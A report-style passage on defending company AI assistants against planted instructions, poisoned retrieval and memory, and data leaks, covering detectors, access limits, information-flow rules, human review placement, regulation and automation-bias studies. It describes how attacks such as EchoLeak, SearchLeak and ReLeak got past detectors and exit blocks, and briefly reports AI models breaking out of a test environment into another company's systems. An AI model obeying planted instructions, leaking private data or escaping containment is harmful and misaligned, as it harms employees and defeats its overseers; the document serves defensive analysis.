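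Memory also weakens any defence that examines one conversation at a time. The assistant might read the applicant's email in January, when no private data is in its context, and save a note with the planted instruction. In February the head of personnel opens the layoff list, and the assistant retrieves the note. Neither conversation contains both an outside email and private data, but the February one meets all the conditions for a leak unless the note is still marked as containing an outsider's content.

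### When an agent's answers become its sources

A false statement can spread further if the agent's outputs go back into the retrieval store. In the severance example, this could happen in four steps:

1. The assistant retrieves the planted wiki page and drafts a staff FAQ that gives a cap of four weeks.
2. The personnel department publishes the FAQ without noticing the error.
3. The store indexes the FAQ, which now has a genuine issuer and a recent date.
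4. Someone deletes the wiki page, but the assistant continues to answer "four weeks" and cites the FAQ.

The copy in the FAQ is more dangerous than the original on the wiki page. A provenance check would have rejected the wiki page but accepts the FAQ because the personnel department issued it. A system that takes a vote among passages may also count the two as independent sources. An outdated rule can spread in the same way without an attacker.

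How far an error spreads depends on whether people correct the copies faster than the agent makes new ones. A simple model is

N(t) = (1 + r − c)ᵗ

where N(t) is the expected number of false documents after t months, starting from one, r is the number of new copies that each existing document gives rise to in a month, and c is the share that somebody corrects or deletes. With invented values of r = 0.3 and c = 0.1, one false document becomes about nine in a year. If the company corrects 40% a month instead, the expected number falls to about 0.3. Real errors won't follow such a smooth curve.

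Instructions can reach an agent by the same route as false facts. The opinion article *AI agents are exposing a security gap* (RK, 2026) describes a case in which one model summarises an untrusted document for a second agent that can change a live system. The second agent receives only the summary and may trust it because it comes from another agent in the same system, even though an outsider has influenced its contents.

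RK also argues that switching to a better model fixes none of these problems. This is right for excessive permissions and missing logs, but it goes too far for planted instructions, because a model that obeys them less often will cause fewer leaks. The article doesn't measure how much less often a better model obeys them, and the size of that reduction matters a great deal.

An agent's output should therefore be no more trusted than its least trusted source. If each item x in the context has a trust level, the output y gets

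trust(y) = min(trust(x₁), …, trust(xₙ))

This rule is the counterpart of the one that gives an answer the highest sensitivity label among its sources. It would give the FAQ the wiki page's low level, and the FAQ would not count as policy until the personnel department had checked the figure against the actual policy. The rule works only if the system recorded what was in the assistant's context when it wrote the FAQ, and if that record stays with the text when an employee copies it into a new document.

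### Keeping instructions apart from data

The most convenient defence would let the assistant read outside emails but never follow instructions in them. Microsoft introduced an early method for this, Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Microsoft (2025) combines it with more robust standing instructions and Prompt Shields, a tool designed to detect planted instructions before they do harm.

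These methods barely reduce the assistant's usefulness, because it can still use everything in the document, but they do not guarantee protection. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's detector for planted instructions, and Faisal reports that the protections failed to block any of the three ReLeak chains. Ravia considers detection inherently difficult. Legitimate emails also contain requests, and good collections of real attacks for training a detector are scarce.

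Even a very good detector gives an attacker who can try repeatedly a fair chance. If it stops 99% of malicious emails and the attacker sends 100 different ones, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This assumes that the detector's errors are independent. They may not be, since an attacker who finds one email that gets past the detector can send it to every employee. The detector is still worth having, because it stops careless attackers and may alert the company to more careful ones.

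A company could also keep untrusted content away from the assistant, for example by excluding all outside mail. This would remove the first condition, but it would also make the assistant useless for answering customers or reading applications, tasks the company may have bought it for.

### Narrowing access

The assistant cannot leak a document it cannot reach, whatever instructions it follows. This is a stronger guarantee than a detector offers, but it covers only the documents that somebody has excluded. The Next Web similarly argues that the next flaw in Copilot will expose less if Copilot indexes less content.

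Fixing the permissions on open folders also helps against this attack. An attacker can reach the layoff list through the mailbox of anyone who can open it, so cutting access from every employee to five people leaves only five mailboxes that lead to it. But those five people need the assistant to work with the list. A data-loss rule, one of the Copilot defences that Cyber Security News lists, could protect the list from this attack, though the head of personnel would then have to write her severance forecast without the assistant.

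A less drastic version restricts the assistant's access only while it is handling untrusted text. The assistant could read the applicant's email or the layoff list, but not both in the same task. This wouldn't affect most requests, but the assistant could no longer compare an outside lawyer's email with the company's own draft.

### Closing the exits

Microsoft's 2025 account of its defences includes "deterministic blocking" of known ways to extract data. Software applies a fixed rule, so the result does not depend on whether the model detects an attack. If the rule forbids Copilot to load images from outside addresses, malicious text cannot override it.

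Blocking known exits for data can leave others open. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak each used an exit that the rules did not cover or did not cover properly. AIAIAI.FYI notes that even a documented block on outgoing traffic from the code sandbox failed. Varonis advises companies to treat every approved service that fetches content from addresses supplied by others as a possible exit, and to clean the assistant's responses before anything displays them. In SearchLeak, one safeguard acted only after the data had left.

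Blocking all the channels through which an assistant can send data out would prevent leaks to outsiders, but the assistant could then no longer send email, show images hosted elsewhere or run code that needs the network. Blocking them also would not protect against false notes in memory or changes to internal records.

### Fixed rules for what may flow where

The Microsoft research paper *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* proposes a more general solution, a system called FIDES. Rebholz explains in an article of the same title that FIDES enforces deterministic policies based on the integrity (how far the system may trust the data) and confidentiality (who may see it) of the data that reaches the model.

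The basic idea of information-flow control fits into two rules:

- Allow an action with consequences only if everything that influenced it is trusted.
- Allow data to go to a recipient only if that recipient may see everything that influenced it.

When the head of personnel's assistant has read both the applicant's email and the layoff list, its context is both untrusted and confidential. The first rule stops it from changing the payroll record, and the second stops it from sending the names to the applicant. Both rules hold even if the model follows the planted instructions completely, which no detector can guarantee.

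The two rules depend on correct labels and on a check of every action and every outgoing message. The draft layoff list in the example has no label, so the second rule might let it through. The rules would not cover a forgotten exit, like those in ReLeak. They also don't protect the answer on the screen, which can still be wrong because of the email.

Applied strictly, the first rule makes the assistant less useful because a single outside passage is enough to make the context untrusted. If 10% of the passages in a store come from outside and the assistant retrieves 20 for each request, about 88% of requests will include at least one outside passage (1 − 0.9²⁰, if outside passages turn up independently). The rule would block actions in all of these requests, although nearly all of them are harmless.

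Part of this loss is avoidable. FIDES is built around a planner, an agent that uses a language model to plan and direct tool calls. If a planner works only from the user's request, and a separate model without tools reads the applicant's email, the email cannot add a step to the plan. The head of personnel could safely get a list of applicants' names and start dates, although an applicant could still supply a false date. She could not ask the assistant to do whatever each email requests, because the next step would have to come from the untrusted text.

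| Defence | Condition it removes | Guarantee | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking and detecting planted instructions | Untrusted content, in most cases | None | Small |
| Excluding outside content | Untrusted content | Yes, for what it excludes | No help with outside mail or web pages |
| Narrowing access | Private data | Yes, for what it excludes | No answers from the excluded documents |
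| Blocking known exits | The way out | Only for those exits | Fewer links, images and connections |
| Information-flow rules | Forbidden combinations of the three | Yes, if labels are right and no exit escapes the check | Blocks many harmless actions unless the planner never reads outside text |

Capabilities, the narrow tokens that *AGENTCAP* proposes, can also block a planted instruction that needs a tool outside the current task. They don't help when the task includes the tool that the attacker wants to misuse. For example, an assistant that answers applicants must be able to email them, so the company has to control what the emails contain or have somebody approve them.

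## Where human reviewers are placed and what they are shown

A company can keep an assistant from sending out the layoff list by, for example, requiring a person to approve every outgoing email. It can also place reviewers at other stages. A review point is a stage at which a person must check a source, an output or an action before work continues. An audit takes place afterwards, so it cannot block the work, but it can correct mistakes and keep them from recurring.

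| Stage | Who reviews | What they see | What they can stop | Faults they could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting a source | The department responsible for the subject | The whole document, its author and its edit history | Its entry into the store | Planted falsehoods, missing labels, a folder that is too open |
| Periodic check | The folder's owner and an administrator | A list of documents with their readers, end dates and labels | Further retrieval | Outdated content, excessive access, missing labels |
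| Reading an output | Someone who knows the subject | The draft and, ideally, its sources | Its release | All four, if the sources are on the screen |
| Approving an action | Someone entitled to take the action themselves | The tool, the recipient or record, and the values | The action | Data going to the wrong person; a false or outdated figure, if they know the right one |
| Audit | Someone who did not do the work | Logs and a sample of finished outputs | Repetition | All four, but after the harm |

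### Checking sources

A personnel officer who has to approve every page about pay would probably reject the false severance cap, because she knows her department never set one. She also sees the whole document, including a "superseded" notice on the cover that the model may never receive. She can't know when the company will replace a correct policy, but she can reject one that has no review date.

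Her approval has to apply to a single version. Otherwise, someone could submit a harmless page and add the false cap the day after she approves it. For US classified information, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) prohibits officials from basing a classification marking on wikis, blogs and similar pages that keep changing if the information there lacks proper markings.

Nobody can review every email and meeting note in this way. A company could limit admission review to documents that the assistant may treat as policy, and let the rest in at a lower level of trust.

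Permissions and dates need rechecking because they can be right when a source is admitted and wrong a year later. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the basis of the US classification system, requires agencies to update their regular distribution of classified information at least once a year, and recipients to report relevant changes in their status. The Information Security Oversight Office requires agencies to review their guidance on what to classify at least every five years.

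Even a yearly check is slow for a company assistant, because a wrong setting would go uncorrected for six months on average. Checks triggered by an event, such as an employee leaving the personnel department or a new policy replacing an old one, would find many errors sooner.

At this stage the reviewer usually works from a list of settings without opening the files. A folder called "Restructuring" that 2,000 people can open would stand out on such a list, but a planted page with a plausible title and a complete record would not.

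### Checking answers and actions

A reviewer who reads the finished answer can catch problems that no single source reveals, such as three internal documents that together identify the people about to lose their jobs. But review delays the answer, and an employee who asks about severance expects a reply in seconds. A company would therefore have to select the outputs worth delaying, such as those that draw on sensitive documents or go to many people.

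Selecting answers for review by their inherited labels can produce too many reviews. If 64% of answers were selected, as in the earlier example, 1,000 questions would lead to about 640 reviews, which would take about 21 hours at two minutes each.

Someone who approves an action needs to see what the software will do, because the agent's description of it may be wrong. For the payroll form, the approver needs to see the employee's name, the field, and the old and new values. The approver can stop an entry of "four weeks", but can't tell from the form that the figure might be wrong unless its source appears beside it.

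Approval before sending also comes too late if the agent has already opened a record it should not have read, which was the most common violation in Zhao and Lin's tests.

### Auditing afterwards

US agencies that classify information must inspect their own work at least once a year, under *Subpart F—Self-Inspections* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Inspectors examine a representative sample of classification decisions, and each agency must authorise officials to correct wrong ones. The agency also reports how much material it reviewed and how many discrepancies it found.

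A company could audit its assistant's answers in the same way, but a random sample measures only common faults well. If one answer in 1,000 contains a planted falsehood, a sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of including one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Auditors would do better to add answers that already look suspicious, such as those that employees have disputed.

How much a company can repair after an audit depends on what the agent did. For example, the company can correct a payroll record before payday, but it cannot undo the disclosure once an employee has seen her name on the layoff list.

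### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is joint advice on AI agents from the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership between the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with five agencies from the other four countries, and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published it on 1 May 2026.

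Its basic rule is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. Taken literally, this rules out an agent that drafts messages from the layoff list, however carefully somebody reviews them. An assistant that reads only published policies could still explain how the company calculates severance pay.

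The guidance recommends human control points throughout an agent's work:

- During a task, people monitor the agent live and can interrupt it.
- At decision-making steps, the agent waits for mandatory approval.
- After the task, people audit what it did and can reverse it.

Human approval matters most for actions where an error could do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. An agent's request to delete logs, for example, should stay in quarantine until a person approves it. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval, based on their likely impact and how easy they are to reverse.

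Agents should also stop and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer, but this helps only if something detects the uncertainty. An assistant that finds the old severance policy may answer "six weeks" without signaling doubt. Fixed triggers, such as two policies that give different figures or a source with no end date, would be more dependable because software can detect them whether or not the model is confident.

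The agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and a person's approval on top of the agents' consensus when the stakes are high. The severance example shows why the agents' agreement may not be enough. Suppose that each of three agents gives a wrong figure 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong 0.1% of the time. If the errors come from a planted page that all three retrieve, they could all be wrong close to 10% of the time. The human approver adds little if she sees only that the agents agree, so she needs a source that they did not choose.

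The guidance recommends supplying agents with retrieved information to reduce made-up answers and other errors. But it also lists the organisational data in a retrieval store among the things that make agents attractive targets, and warns that outside sources such as web search can bring in planted instructions. Retrieval can correct a model's mistakes only if the documents are sound. The agencies add that even an agent with retrieved documents may answer partly from its training, often without indicating this.

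They therefore want agents to show where key parts of a response came from, and logs to record which tools an agent used and what it retrieved. They acknowledge that these logs can be very large and repetitive, and that agents may work faster than people can monitor them. Reviewers should prioritize high-risk incidents, including cases where a safeguard was triggered or a person refused an action.

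The guidance confines agents to low-risk tasks but also provides for high-stakes actions. One reason is that an agent may move from one to the other, which designers are expected to prevent. Another is that the agencies expect organisations to extend agents' access and autonomy in stages. In July, after OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to start with lower-risk uses. It also called for human approval of "high-impact or sensitive actions", which implies that some agents will eventually take them.

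The May guidance illustrates risks with invented scenarios and reports no measurements of its controls. It is good evidence of what six security agencies consider prudent, but it doesn't show how many errors a reviewer at each point would catch.

### Derivative classification

Governments, courts and hospitals have long reviewed work drawn from sensitive material. The closest parallel to an assistant's summary is derivative classification, in which an official writes a new document from classified ones. Under the White House order, someone who extracts or summarises classified information doesn't need the authority to make the original classification decisions. They must respect those decisions, carry the markings forward, and put their name or personal identifier on the result. They must also take training at least every two years or lose their authority to apply the markings.

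ISOO requires the new document to carry a "Derived From" line that identifies the source, its date and, where available, the office that issued it. If there are several sources, the author must attach a list. Each paragraph must be marked with its own classification level, and the whole document takes the highest level of any part.

Two other rules in the order are relevant to faults in a company's data store. A classified source remains classified even if some required markings are missing, and whoever uses it must ask a classification authority to add them. A company could likewise require staff to ask the owner of an unlabelled file, such as the layoff list, before using it. The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of harmless items if together they reveal something that needs protection.

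This procedure protects secrets but doesn't test whether a statement is true. An official could copy an outdated figure from a secret memo, mark it correctly and still mislead readers, though the list of sources makes the error easier to discover. Anyone with authorised access who thinks a marking is wrong can challenge it, and ISOO requires agencies to give a first written response, or at least an acknowledgement, within 60 days.

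The rules have changed little for AI. A March notice (ISOO, 2026) applies the existing requirements and prohibits staff from entering classified or controlled information into systems that are not approved for it. It contains no separate procedure for reviewing AI-written text, so an official who issues an AI-drafted summary presumably has the same duties as one who wrote it unaided.

### Privilege review

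In a US lawsuit, each side may have to give the other thousands of documents, but it can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. Before a side hands anything over, reviewers working for its lawyers read the documents and decide which to release, redact or withhold. These reviewers judge the original documents, while someone checking an assistant's answer judges a summary.

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure require a party that withholds a document as privileged to describe it well enough for the other side to assess that claim, without revealing the protected content. Lawyers usually do this in a list called a privilege log. Since December 2025, the parties have also had to discuss early in the case when and how they will provide this information.

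If a party reports that it released a privileged document by accident, the rules also require the recipient to promptly return or destroy it, or set it aside until the court settles any dispute. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party generally keeps its privilege if it took reasonable steps to prevent the release and acted promptly to correct it. Under the official explanatory note, which predates today's language models, screening with advanced software may count as reasonable steps.

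A company has less chance of recovering from a mistake because, even if it deletes an answer from an employee's screen, no court will order her to disregard what she has read.

### Clinical sign-off

Hospitals already use this kind of review for AI-written text, such as the notes that ambient scribe software drafts by listening to consultations. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health* tells organisations to ensure that users review and approve outputs before any further action, and to audit clinical documentation continually. According to NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, staff must check the notes before adding them to a patient's record, and they remain responsible for the notes' accuracy. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that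 the guidance recommends additional validation in more complex cases, such as translation.

The clinician also decides whether information belongs in the record. For example, when a patient mentions a relative's illness, NHS England advises the clinician to remove it during the review if, in their professional opinion, it isn't needed. Staff can also mark an entry as produced by AI scribing software, so later readers know where the text came from.

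LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* reports that a practitioner must sign AI-transcribed records to authenticate them, and that Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, may deny claims without the right signatures. CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* says that a practitioner need not rewrite a medical student's note but must review, verify, sign and date it.

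The clinician was present at the consultation and can check the draft against her own memory, which a company reviewer often cannot do. A personnel officer who reads "four weeks" can check it only if she knows the policy or opens it. Requiring the same signature from her without giving her an independent way to check the output would mainly determine who is blamed for errors.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

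Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it to take. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

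- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

These requirements cover what overseers must be able to do, and for most uses Article 14 doesn't require anyone to read each output before release. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 also doesn't specify what a review screen must show, so a company could give its overseers a stop button and good training without showing them the date of any source.

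The requirement does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that listed systems on the market before the 2027 date are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline records that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

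An assistant that helps managers decide whom to lay off would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes decisions on ending employment, but one that explains the severance policy probably would not.

### The severance answer on a review screen

Suppose the assistant drafts a reply telling an employee that she is due twelve weeks' pay for six years of service, but that a cap of four weeks applies, and that her name is on a draft layoff list. A personnel officer has to approve the reply. The top of the officer's screen shows the intended reader, the employee who asked. Below the draft, a table links each statement to its source.

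| Statement | Source | Issued by | Applies | Label | Who can open the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks' pay per year | Severance policy | Personnel department | From 1 January 2026 | Internal | All staff |
| Six years of service | Payroll record | Payroll system | Today | Confidential | The employee and personnel |
| Cap of four weeks | Wiki page | One employee, this morning | Not recorded | None | All staff |
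| Name on a layoff list | Draft list | One manager | Not recorded | None | All staff |
| Retrieved but not used | Earlier severance policy | Personnel department | Until 31 December 2025 | Internal | All staff |

The officer first checks the twelve-week figure. The rule behind it comes from her own department and still applies, and two weeks for each of six years is twelve weeks. The cap comes from a wiki page that her department didn't issue, so she deletes the sentence about the cap and reports the page.

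The officer can catch the layoff list only by checking the intended reader, shown at the top of the screen, because the list's permissions allow the employee to open it and no label forbids its use. A manager would hardly want her to learn of a possible dismissal from a chat window. The officer removes the sentence drawn from the list and asks the manager to restrict access to the folder. The rest of the answer is confidential because it uses the employee's payroll record, but she is entitled to read it.

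These fields are useful only if their contents come from reliable places. The issuer and dates should come from the publishing system and the edit log, not from the page itself. The list of sources should come from the retrieval log as well as the assistant's citations, which can leave out a harmful source, as in the EchoLeak attack. If the assistant bases a statement on its training, the source field should be visibly empty.

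The screen can still mislead the officer when the assistant fails to retrieve a relevant document. If the search had found only the earlier policy, and nobody had recorded its end date, the screen would show a genuine source from the right department with nothing obviously wrong. A simple addition would be software that looks for newer policies from the same issuer on the same subject and shows them beside the draft. Experiments on human reviewers can help show whether a busy officer would read all these fields.

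### Whether the reviewer may see the material

The personnel officer has now seen the layoff list. If she wasn't supposed to know about it, the review itself has disclosed it, even though she stopped the answer from reaching the employee.

US rules give reviewers no general exemption. Under the White House order, a person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement and they need to know the information. For certain especially protected programmes, an agency head can limit the government oversight office's access to its director and one other employee, or to the director alone if the programme is extraordinarily sensitive.

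A company can apply the same principle by allowing a reviewer to see an answer only if they may read all n of its sources:

Reviewers(y) = {v : P(v, d₁) ∧ … ∧ P(v, dₙ)}

Here v is a possible reviewer, y the answer, and P the company's access rule. The condition can leave very few eligible reviewers. If five people are allowed to read the layoff list and three are allowed to read an employee's medical file, perhaps only one is allowed to read both, and an answer that draws on both has to wait for that person's review. An eligible reviewer may also have a conflict of interest, for instance if her own name is on the layoff list.

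Hiding the protected parts lets more people review the rest. The screen could list a source's author, date and type but not its content, as a privilege log does. The officer could then check the severance figure while the head of personnel checks the sentence about the list. But even a description can reveal too much, and the words "draft layoff list" would tell the officer most of what she shouldn't know. The White House order addresses this problem by letting agencies refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when its existence is itself classified.

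Review creates copies that also need protection. A queue of drafts awaiting approval contains the passages that reviewers are supposed to stop, and the retrieval log may contain them too. If the assistant indexes either one, an employee could find the names even after the manager has closed off the original folder. The company has to keep both out of the retrieval store, restrict who can open them and delete drafts it no longer needs.

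For a routine question about severance, the manager can avoid much of this trouble by restricting access to the folder before the assistant searches on the employee's behalf. The list then never enters the draft, and any personnel officer entitled to see the payroll record can review the answer.

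## How well human review catches bad outputs

The personnel officer in the severance example caught the false cap because she read the source column and knew what her department had issued. A busier reviewer might show automation bias by approving a fluent, cited answer despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. Approving "four weeks" would be an error of commission, and failing to notice that the assistant never found the current policy would be an error of omission.

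### Physicians checking an AI's answers

Most of the recent controlled studies come from medicine. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the officer's task. In this study, 46 physicians first answered 16 dermatology questions each on their own. They then saw a retrieval-augmented agent's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the agent's answers, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

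What they did when they disagreed with the agent depended heavily on the citations:

| Situation | Physician thought a citation supported the agent | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Agent wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row rests on only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not vary the citations, so some physicians may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already convinced them. The study hid the titles of the sources, which a company's review screen could show. Still, these physicians seem to have sometimes relied on a citation instead of using it to check the answer.

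In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians trained in AI still scored lower when some of the AI recommendations available to them were wrong. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points.

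The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, whose accuracy fell well below their unaided level when the AI gave wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammography experiment that found larger effects. When a supposed AI product suggested the wrong category, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%.

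These experiments contain far more errors than a good assistant would make. In the mammography study, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the model's error in 93 of those 120 readings (78%). In 81 of the 93, they had also been wrong without AI, so 12 right diagnoses became wrong, while 477 wrong diagnoses became right. Automation bias did little damage in this trial, but that was due more to the model's accuracy than to the pathologists' checking.

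Some studies find that people distrust AI too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and US military cadets in 3.9%, while both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

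Differences between reviewers may explain part of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, and stronger among paid online workers with no stake in the answer. A personnel officer checking a severance figure is an expert doing her own job, but by her two-hundredth routine approval of the week she may behave more like the online workers.

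### Explanations, warnings and deciding first

Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch bad answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. This suggests that showing reviewers the exact sentence from the severance policy would help more than showing them a paragraph of the assistant's reasoning.

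The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when a correction took extra work. An officer who can approve an answer with one click but must fill in a form to reject it will probably approve more answers than she should.

General signals of confidence have little effect on how people judge an answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a chatbot's answer with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or no signal. The signals slightly changed how accurate people thought the answer was, and their effect on trust disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. One user interviewed for the same project took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't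 need to do that".

A warning about a particular answer is more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not show how much each cue contributed. The other models could also draw on medical knowledge from their training, but they would need their own access to the right document to check an answer about a private severance policy.

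Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer, known as cognitive forcing, also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. The officer could look up the policy and work out "twelve weeks" before she opens the draft. This would use up much of the time the assistant was meant to save, and it does not fully prevent over-reliance. The physicians in the dermatology study also answered first, but they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the agent's error.

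### Whether readers open the sources

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did and 1.4% said they always did.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems and tracked their use of the references. The click rate was only about 12% even on the system where students engaged most, yet their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for a precise rate, but being told to judge accuracy should have made them more careful than usual.

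*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 exchanges from conversation logs. When users responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, they asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. The logs do not record clicks, so some users may have checked silently. But many had nothing to click on, because only 1.33% of these answers contained a written-out web address, although 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority.

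Readers who don't check the sources miss many errors. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, put 11,200 questions from online expert forums to ten models with web search and compared 761,495 citations with the pages they cited. In 30.6% of cases, the answer distorted its source or made a claim the source did not contain. That rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. In 27.1% of cases, the type of source was unsuitable for the subject. Models with less of one fault tended to have more of the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time, while a Claude Haiku model had rates of 30.1% and 12.3%.

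A language model did the grading, though it agreed well with human graders on samples. The rates also come from web search, whereas a company assistant restricted to approved policies would avoid most unsuitable sources. It could still misstate the policy it cites, and a reviewer would find the error only by opening the policy.

### Permission prompts and fatigue

The best data on approving actions come from Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask its user for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented,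 so they don't approve everything, though people may reject a plan over taste.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have approved them quickly from the start.

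The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automated check. But even reviewers who caught three times as many dangerous commands would have approved most of them.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

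Companies are also giving up some human approvals. The security company Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported in October that 70% said their organisations now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. These organisations may still require approval for other actions. Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes, although 84% said they could see how AI systems access data. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, adds that 24% said AI had accessed data it should not have.

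Illumio recommends restricting what systems can reach, and it sells products that do this. A separate survey of 3,600 decision-makers supports the same conclusion. More than half said their AI could act on its own, according to *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### How much people can review

The time needed to review every output is

hours = N · t / 60

where N is the number of outputs and t the minutes spent on each. The session that Chanda and colleagues designed had 16 questions and an estimated length of 20 to 30 minutes, or roughly 1.25 to 1.9 minutes per question. Suppose that 2,000 employees each ask the assistant five questions a day. Reviewing all 10,000 answers at that pace would take 208 to 313 hours a day. If one person can review for six hours a day, the company would need 35 to 52 full-time reviewers.

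A company could review a random sample instead. If a share p of all outputs is bad, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of bad outputs | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |

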